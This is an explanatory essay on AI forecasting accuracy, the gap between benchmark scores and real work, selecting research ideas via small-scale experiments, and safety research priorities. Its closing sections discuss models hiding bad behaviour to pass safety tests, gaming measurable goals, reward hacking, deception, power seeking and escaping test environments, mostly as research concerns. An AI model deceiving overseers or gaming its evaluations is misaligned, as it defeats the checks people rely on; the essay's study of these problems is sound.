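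Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Even with an S-curve, the forecast can depend heavily on the starting score. At the end of 2024, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% within a single month, when OpenAI announced o3. A year later it was 40.7%. An S-curve through 2% and 40.7% gives about 91% for September 2026, close to the actual score of 94%, while one through 24% and 40.7% gives about 55%. Epoch also corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so part of the late rise may come from the corrections.

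Forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. They overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Revenue has since broken that pattern, but employment and GDP have not. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on either by now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected AI to eliminate whole classes of jobs, but now describes himself as "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Thubron's *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*.

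### Dates, levels and particular skills

An error in the level a forecast predicts can often be restated as an error in its date. If a forecast of 3 hours for December comes true in April, its date was eight months too late. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, 3 hours in April would become about 11 by December, nearly four times the forecast. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thinks he is on track, but that rate would make his forecast too low as well. On a benchmark, however, a few points near the top can take a long time to gain, while 20 points in the steep middle may take only a few months.

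Time is therefore the fairer unit for comparing forecasts of different things. The extrapolation of Epoch's index was about a month late at the faster rate and would have been about 13 months late at the older rate. The superforecasters' revenue figure was at least five months late, Apollo's central date for RE-Bench about a year, and Todd's expectation of 97% on FrontierMath by 2030 more than three years. Longer forecasts have more room for error, so the comparison exaggerates the index's advantage.

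The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm it. OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

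Forecasts about dangerous skills were mixed too. In the Epoch AI survey, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity during 2025 and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating as well. Many respondents had thought models would struggle to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

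So the record supports the view that broad trends are easier to forecast than particular skills, but less strongly than the index alone suggests, because a forecaster also had to notice in 2024 that the trend had changed. Wei's verifier's law helped somewhat in predicting the order in which skills improved, since it would have put mathematics early, but it gives no dates. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became one of the few people to predict AI's success on a major open problem. With so many people making forecasts, one correct prediction may have been luck.

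## Whether benchmark gains carry over to work that is hard to check

Forecasters have mostly been tested on benchmarks scored by software. Much of the work that people pay for is instead judged by whether a colleague accepts it or a customer wants it. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that models do worse on such work than their benchmark scores suggest, but they disagree about how much worse and whether the gap is closing.

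### The same code, judged twice

Software allows the cleanest comparison, because people can review exactly the code that passed an automatic test. METR (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of bugs from real software projects. It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

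Reviewers disagree with one another, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would accept its work on 34% of the bugs. The models' approval rates were on average 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

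Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the bug. Claude 4 Opus passed about as many reviews as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fixed many bugs that the older model had not, but the code was poorly written.

METR found only weak evidence that the gap is widening. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. In one of the three projects, approval rates rose faster than test scores.

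The size of the gap is also uncertain. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. But according to OpenAI, programmers write these tests to confirm one particular fix, so a different fix that is just as good can fail them. METR checked its assumption by having maintainers review failed changes for 27 bugs. They found a good change for only one bug, but with so few cases the true share could be several times higher.

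On the other hand, fixes in METR's sample averaged only about 17 lines, and larger changes give a model more chances to do something a maintainer dislikes. An earlier METR study used changes averaging more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes. A software vendor's blog post, Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), describes a newer benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition that scores changes against criteria set by maintainers. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. Those tasks were hard by design, so the score is weak evidence about ordinary bugs, but it shows that newer models had not closed the gap everywhere.

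### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmark tasks come with descriptions that somebody has already cleaned up, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates for work that its researchers hand to agents. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and how often agents finish it on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

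Rates differed greatly between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives two that OpenAI left out of its opening summary, for answering technical questions and for building training environments:

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
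| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may account for only part of the rise. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring and inference code, and agents never improved on the rates in the table. The overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 46% if monitoring grew from 10% to 39% of the tasks. Researchers who come to trust an agent may also give it harder work, which would make the rise understate the agents' improvement.

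### Does ease of checking explain the order?

Verifier's law, the claim that AI improves first at whatever is easiest to check, does not predict the order in the table. An engineer can test a new version of inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, by giving it the same inputs as the old version, comparing the outputs and timing both. Yet agents do worst at inference code and nearly three times as well at answering technical questions, which no test suite can grade.

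One possible reason is that success rates are less trustworthy where work is hard to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work an agent appears to have finished can contain mistakes that take a person much effort to correct. A faulty program tends to crash or fail its tests, but people may believe a wrong answer to a technical question. If researchers noticed only half of the wrong answers, an agent that was right 44% of the time would appear to succeed 72% of the time.

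The tasks also differ in difficulty. Much of monitoring a training run is noticing that it has crashed or that the loss has risen sharply. Inference code has to coordinate many processors, and some of its faults appear only under heavy use. Testing for those faults takes time and expensive hardware. Wei puts great weight on the speed of checking, so by his criteria inference code is less checkable than it first appears.

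So the table is poor evidence for or against the law. A fair test would compare easily checked tasks with others of the same length and difficulty. Broader categories don't settle the question either. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, the category that a computer can test most directly.

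A training environment includes the procedure that scores a model's attempts. Developers need many more of these procedures to train models on work that has no answer key. If agents succeed at building environments only 29% of the time, people will still have to do much of that work.

### What a 46% success rate is worth

Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and a failed attempt is worthless. The agent saves 0.46 × 3 hours on average, or about 83 minutes, so it is worth using only if the researcher spends less time than that explaining the task and checking the result. Checking that a training run started properly takes a few minutes, but checking a data analysis for a subtle mistake may take as long as doing the analysis, in which case an agent with the same success rate saves no time.

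In 2025, METR published the surprising result that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, even though the best models of the time could already pass the tests on 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. Maintainers often reject code that passes the tests, which may be part of the reason for the slowdown. METR thinks the result is slightly less surprising now that it knows how often they do so.

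OpenAI's researchers think they benefit from the company's agents. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred its newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model combined, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). In another survey, of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The respondents were answering hypothetical questions and work for the company that makes the agents, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents are useful only on tests.

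### Research without a marking scheme

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

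Two papers are a very small sample. The judges had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, so they were well informed but perhaps hard to please. Still, the third position predicts the split between engineering and results, because an agent can tell whether its code runs but not whether its finding is worth reporting.

METR tried something similar on a larger scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's measurements and includes tasks requiring judgement. One task asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers then scored. Another asked models to score philosophical arguments. Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot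 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned what benchmarks measure, told the magazine that he welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by the results, and thought much more work was needed. A pass-or-fail verdict such as "not useful" can hide steady progress, so METR would have to grade the failures to find out whether models are getting closer to useful work.

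### More activity than results

Researchers can also avoid benchmarks by measuring what reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

Bottlenecks could account for much of the difference. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 35 for coding and 65 for deciding what to build, reviewing and fixing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 35 hours shrink to 12.5 and the release takes 77.5 hours. The team can then make 29% more releases, close to the measured figure, even if the extra code is as good as the old. Poorer code would also hold back releases, because people would have to spend longer reviewing it. The download figures suggest a further limit, since a new release doesn't create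 new users.

OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. In October, its agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, eleven times as much as in May. Yet the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the difference is weak evidence of any acceleration. Work done in October would mostly affect later models, and the extra hours may include much low-value work. In September, OpenAI cautioned that more lines of code don't translate directly into research progress and that compute may increasingly limit how quickly researchers can run experiments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

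The strongest claim that AI is already speeding up AI development concerns Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. In a report published on 5 November, they estimated that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) points out that the study was not a controlled experiment and that the gains may not extend to research with less clear goals.

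Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most informative. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is much more worried, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, so AI's contribution remains uncertain.

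### Do time horizons overstate real work?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the companies' data to challenge METR's well-known time horizons at an 80% success rate. He calculates that on real research tasks, agents succeed 80% of the time only when the task would take a person up to about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an allowance for impossible requests and faulty tools.

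He compared these with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a five-point gain has roughly corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates were about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. Other projections were further off, and the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times.

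Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the particular problem, while an expert who works on that code every day may be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten leaves a factor of three or four. If horizons double every four months, that is a delay of seven or eight months, which hardly discredits the trend. But ten was METR's upper estimate, and dividing by a smaller number would give a longer delay.

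Naam's more serious claim is that real horizons are falling further behind benchmark horizons. If both doubled at the same rate, real horizons would stay a fixed number of months behind. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

The choice of 80% matters a great deal here. OpenAI's two sets of success rates allow a rough check, if we treat the tasks as three and six hours long and assume that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length doubles:

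| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 54 minutes | About 2.4 hours |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

At 80%, the horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which supports Naam. At 50%, it grew by a factor of more than 2.5, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. All four figures also depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

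Slow growth at the 80% success level doesn't necessarily mean that agents are slow to learn. Some requests are unclear or impossible, however short they are. If one in ten requests is like this, an agent has to succeed at about 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he says none of his main conclusions change much, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine the failed tasks to count how many were unclear or impossible.

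METR's update, released the same day as his essay, adds tasks much longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's interpretation that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If the week refers to a 50% success rate, as METR's headline figures do, it is about 17 times the 2.4 hours in the table. Most of that gap could come from the difference between newcomers and experts.

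Other replies to this kind of scepticism cite several measures that agree. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic, Mouthy Infidel, who points out that METR's horizons, Epoch's index and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth. Hanania sides with Naam, and he is right on this point. Those measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, so their agreement can't show how well the gains carry over to other tasks.

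The relevant time horizon depends on whether the user can check the work. The 50% horizon, which has been rising quickly, suits an engineer with a good test suite. For a manager who can't tell a sound market analysis from one that is only plausible, even the 80% horizon overstates how long a task the model can be trusted with.

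## Choosing which research ideas to scale up

An AI company has many more research ideas than it can try at full size, so its researchers test ideas on small models and scale up the ones that look best. A good idea gets scaled up only if it also does well in small models and some test measures the improvement. What the company works on therefore depends partly on how well small experiments predict large ones and on which skills are easy to measure.

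### What experiments cost

Final training runs take only a small part of research computing budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. They repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai.

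The rest went on experiments, including what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run, but also on synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates also measure spending rather than operations, and experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do. If a final run takes 10% of the money but uses its processors twice as efficiently as the other work does, it performs about 18% of the operations.

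An earlier study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), gives final runs a larger share. It estimates that developing a model, including failed attempts and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, which means the final run takes 25% to 83% of the total. Lourie and colleagues cite this study as evidence that experiments dominate the cost of development, but the range is too wide to show that. Cottier and colleagues also counted only the work behind one model, using evidence from models such as GPT-3, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers did in a year. The evidence that experiments dominate therefore comes mainly from three companies, though it is consistent across all three.

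### Ranking ideas on small models

The simplest way to choose is to train a small model on each candidate recipe, rank the results and use the winner for the large run. A company that does this rarely finds out whether another recipe would have done better, because it trains only the winner at full size.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) scaled up all 25 of the pretraining data recipes they tested, including those that did poorly in small models. The recipes differed in their sources and in how strictly they filtered the text. The team trained models on each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. Then they compared the ranking of recipes at each smaller size with the ranking at 1 billion.

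They measure decision accuracy, the share of all pairs of recipes for which the small runs correctly predict which one does better at the target size. Random guessing would score 50%. A forecast with smaller errors can still pick the wrong recipe. If two recipes will score 60% and 62%, a forecast of 50% and 52% is ten points too low for both but ranks them correctly, while a forecast of 61.5% and 61% is much closer but ranks them wrongly.

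Comparing 25 recipes two at a time gives 300 pairs. Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 240 of these pairs (80%) correctly, judged by their average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

Some of the wrongly ranked pairs were probably near-ties. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores for some recipes had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across seeds on most tests. Picking the worse of two nearly equal recipes does a company little harm, but it lowers decision accuracy as much as any other mistake. But a company that wants the single best recipe has to tell the leading candidates apart, and those may be the hardest pairs to rank.

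Decision accuracy also depended heavily on the test. The small models ranked the options usefully on ARC-Easy's school science questions with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, almost no rankings were better than chance unless they came from the target models near the end of training.

The largest runs in the study used about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what leading models use. The results show that small runs can predict how data recipes will rank with roughly forty times as much compute, but not that the ranking would hold for leading models. The study took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost between $1.2 million and $2.5 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for similar chips. That is cheap for a leading company but not for most universities.

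### Ideas that win small and lose large

Ranking training recipes at one model size picks the wrong one if another overtakes it as models grow. Something similar happened with Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared it mathematically with the Chinchilla rule that replaced it. The two were about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's group had tested, but Kaplan's rule became less efficient beyond it. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, a developer using Kaplan's rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one using the Chinchilla rule to reach the same loss. For many models, it is unclear whether developers followed Kaplan's rule.

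Magnusson and colleagues expected scaling laws to help here, since fitting a curve to each recipe can show that two curves will cross. They tried eight ways of fitting the curves, but none beat simply ranking the recipes at one model size with the same compute. This implies that few real crossings occurred among their recipes. The measured curves crossed often, but the team found it hard to tell true crossings from noise.

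If a company chooses a recipe that does worse at scale than forecast, it can notice the shortfall as it trains larger models and stop before the final run. Dropping an idea that would have helped only at scale is harder to correct, because no later run includes it.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the biggest improvement of the past decade, looks like a much smaller improvement in small experiments. They define an idea's gain as the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. If a new design needs 10^20 operations to reach the same loss as the old one does with 10^21, its gain is 10. They measured the transformer's gain over the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

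The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which it reaches with about 10^15 operations, and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves gave a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and about 352 at 2023 levels for an early transformer trained by Kaplan's rule. Together, the improvements considered give a gain of about 3,360 at 2023 levels but only about 20 at 10^16 operations.

The extrapolation spans a wide range of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest model would have used about 10^17 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 level. The result also depends on one assumed value for the loss floor and on how well the group tuned the LSTMs. They note that researchers have studied LSTM scaling very little, so better settings might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the transformer and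 the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the total gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. It compared hundreds of published models and found that algorithmic progress had a negligible effect on the scaling exponents. But it modelled the change as gradual, which would fit a single jump from one type of network to another poorly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scales as established and considers an extreme case, in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until the company has enough compute to use it.

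Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of ideas that make small models worse and large ones better, but they don't give an example. Small experiments could not find such an idea. The transformer isn't an example, because it was already well ahead in tiny models. A researcher who tested it there would have underestimated it but not dropped it.

Their other results support the use of small tests. They reversed four improvements that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, including the placement of its normalization layers, and the older version scaled almost exactly like the modern one. Small runs should give a fair measure of changes like these, provided that researchers test them together as well as separately. Multiplying the gains from separate tests predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. A company that scaled up several ideas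 based on separate tests could expect nearly three times the gain it would get.

### Benchmarks that cannot separate small models

Even if research ideas rank in the same order at every model size, a small experiment can show that order only if its test can distinguish between the models. If one training recipe is truly better by 1 percentage point, and each recipe's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point, a researcher who compares one run of each will pick the better recipe 76% of the time. If the test is so hard that small models score barely above the minimum, the true difference may shrink to 0.1 points. With the same variation between runs, the researcher will then pick the better recipe only 53% of the time.

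Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this problem on 30 benchmarks, using 375 open models according to their abstract and 465 according to their introduction. They define "signal" as the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a benchmark, and "noise" as how much one model's score moves between checkpoints at the end of training, both relative to the average score. Neither predicted decision accuracy well alone, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79.

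Heineman and colleagues used Magnusson's 25 data recipes to see how well models of 150 million parameters predicted the ranking at 1 billion. They scored the models first in the usual way, by right answers, and then by bits per byte, the measure of surprise described earlier, applied here to the text of the correct answers:

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
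|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89% | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73% | 73% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% |

The mathematics rows show how a benchmark can steer research. If a researcher found a better way to select mathematical training text and tested it on a model of 150 million parameters, the usual score would be no better than a coin toss at detecting the improvement. A colleague with a better source of general knowledge could show a gain on MMLU, and the gain would probably be real. If both asked for compute, the colleague would have stronger evidence, even if the mathematics idea were just as good. These results document the missing signal but not a project cancelled because of it, since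 companies seldom publish the ideas they drop.

The 90% for mathematics in the last column uses bits per byte for both the small and the large models. It means that small models predict which recipe will make a large model assign higher probability to correct solutions, not which large model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues still judged the large models by right answers, and used the probability of the correct answer only for the small models. Decision accuracy for programming then rose from about chance to 80%. For mathematics, it stayed near chance whichever measure they used for the small models, and passed 80% only when they also changed the measure for the large models.

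Researchers who study small-scale methods face the same pressure. Magnusson and colleagues chose their ten tests because models of up to 1 billion parameters can make progress on them, and Lourie and colleagues required tests that "show signal at small scales" when they compared the two placements of normalization layers. These choices were sensible, but as a result the evidence that small experiments work comes mostly from skills that small models already have. Research judgement is at a greater disadvantage than mathematics, because it lacks an agreed score even for large models. A company that chooses ideas by the available scores will therefore favour work on other skills, even without any distortion from Goodhart's law.

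### Ways to keep more good ideas

Companies can reduce these errors by testing ideas at several model sizes, using finer-grained scores, improving the benchmarks, or reserving some compute for ideas that do poorly in small tests. Some of these methods cost much more than others.

Testing at several sizes takes a lot of compute because each doubling of model size quadruples the amount needed if the training text grows in proportion. Training 25 candidates at 150 million parameters takes a little over half the compute of one run at 1 billion, and also training each one at 300 million brings the total to nearly three such runs. A company could train all 25 at 150 million, the best five at 300 million and the best two at 1 billion. That would take about as much compute as three runs at 1 billion, compared with 25 if it trained every candidate at that size.

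The first round of that tournament would eliminate any idea that beats the standard recipe only at large scale. To keep such ideas, the company would have to look at both each candidate's rank and how its gain changes with size. Suppose an idea has a gain of 0.70 at 10^20 operations and 0.85 at 10^21, so it is worse than the standard recipe at both sizes but is catching up. If the gain keeps growing by the same factor, it will be about 2.2 at 10^26. With a 5% error in each measurement, that figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.9. This is too uncertain to justify a final run, but it is a good reason to run one more test at a larger size.

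Finer scores take almost no extra compute, because the company only has to read probabilities from models it has already trained. Magnusson and colleagues found that on five of their ten tests, the probability of the correct answer gave better rankings than accuracy at small sizes. With that kind of score, models using 0.01% of the target's compute could rank recipes with more than 80% accuracy on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. But ordinary accuracy tended to give better rankings once the compute was within a factor of ten of the target's, so a company should switch to it as it scales up. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also takes little compute, though it helps less. It raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% across Heineman's 30 benchmarks combined.

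Improving a benchmark takes more human work. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that using only the best 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the whole exam. They suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor questions, since ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven. Keeping only the subjects that separate small models may also steer research further toward skills that small models can show, because it removes the subjects where improvement shows only in large models.

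None of these measures would help with an idea that shows no sign of working at any affordable size. A company could reserve part of its research compute for ideas that fail the small tests. Five per cent of OpenAI's 2024 research budget would have been $250 million, enough for 50 tests if a large enough test of one idea costs $5 million. An idea that doubles the efficiency of final runs costing $500 million is worth roughly another $500 million of compute, so the reserve would break even if one idea in 100 succeeded. At MiniMax, 5% would have been about $7 million, enough for one test. Its final runs cost about $32 million, so about one idea in six would have to succeed for the reserve to break even.

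Large companies can therefore try more long shots, but they may be less willing to. Epoch AI suggests that leading companies may stay with proven methods because a failed gamble on a huge training run is so expensive, while companies with little compute have to take risks on ideas that might save a great deal of it. Setting aside some compute for medium-sized tests would limit the losses when an idea fails. Outsiders don't know whether any company does this, since companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

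Nobody knows the success rate of ideas that small tests reject, because almost nobody tests them further. A company could estimate it by choosing some of the reserve's projects at random from the rejected ideas. If one in 100 were valuable, the reserve in the OpenAI example would only just break even. The company would have good reason to distrust its small tests if the rate were one in 20.

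## Setting priorities for safety research and limits on development

Safety researchers compete with everyone else at an AI company for compute and staff. They are at a disadvantage when the company prefers ideas with good scores, because many of their goals are hard to score. For example, nobody has a quick test of whether a model would tell its developers the truth when a lie would go unnoticed. Safety researchers also have to prepare for skills that can't be predicted from a forecast of the loss, such as breaking out of a test environment.

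In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts AI safety research with car safety. Engineers can test a car, see what went wrong and try another design, and he thinks most research on making AI more capable works the same way. A good result on an AI safety test is less informative, because a model that hides its bad behaviour well can also pass. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his drug use so well that he seemed unusually clean.

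### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano gave the best-known form of the argument in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He imagines trying to convince Bob to vote for Alice. He could try many approaches and keep the ones that work, because he would soon see Bob's reaction. But if he wanted to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, he would have no quick way to tell whether he had helped. Similarly, it is easier to tell whether reported crime has fallen than whether crime has been prevented.

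People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap by letting people try a great many strategies. Suppose a city wants less reported crime. If it tries three policies, it may never think of making crimes tedious to report. A system that searches through thousands of policies probably will, and it may select that policy if it is cheaper than preventing crime. Christiano fears a slow catastrophe in which powerful systems pursue easily measured goals and human reasoning becomes too weak to steer them. Six years later, Wei described much the same gap in his "verifier's law", mostly as a guide to what AI would soon do well.

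There is some reason to doubt that this will happen, because people have usually noticed when a new tool solved the wrong problem. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented an important optimisation method in the 1940s, used it to plan his own diet, and the computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, got 200 bouillon cubes a day, and eventually relied on common sense instead. But Dantzig could see that the diet was absurd and was free to ignore it. It is much harder to catch an error that looks like success, or one made by a system that acts without waiting for approval. The medical models that learned to satisfy a rubric while making more false claims are a small example of an error that looks like success.

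In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the slow version of the story is unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. Christiano was describing the most likely ways to fail, but he thought the median outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The disagreement depends on whether AI can help with the safety problems that are hardest to score, because the rest might grow if people could fix only the measurable ones.

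### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents can do the measurable part of safety research. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covers ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, obeying instructions hidden in data, and complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

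For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and spent about half an hour on one processor training a small open model, usually with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

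gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the gap closed across the benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another gives a geometric mean of 20%, although the ordinary average is about 43%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

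According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains mostly carried over to Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Safety work guided by scores should therefore use several that measure the same failure in different ways.

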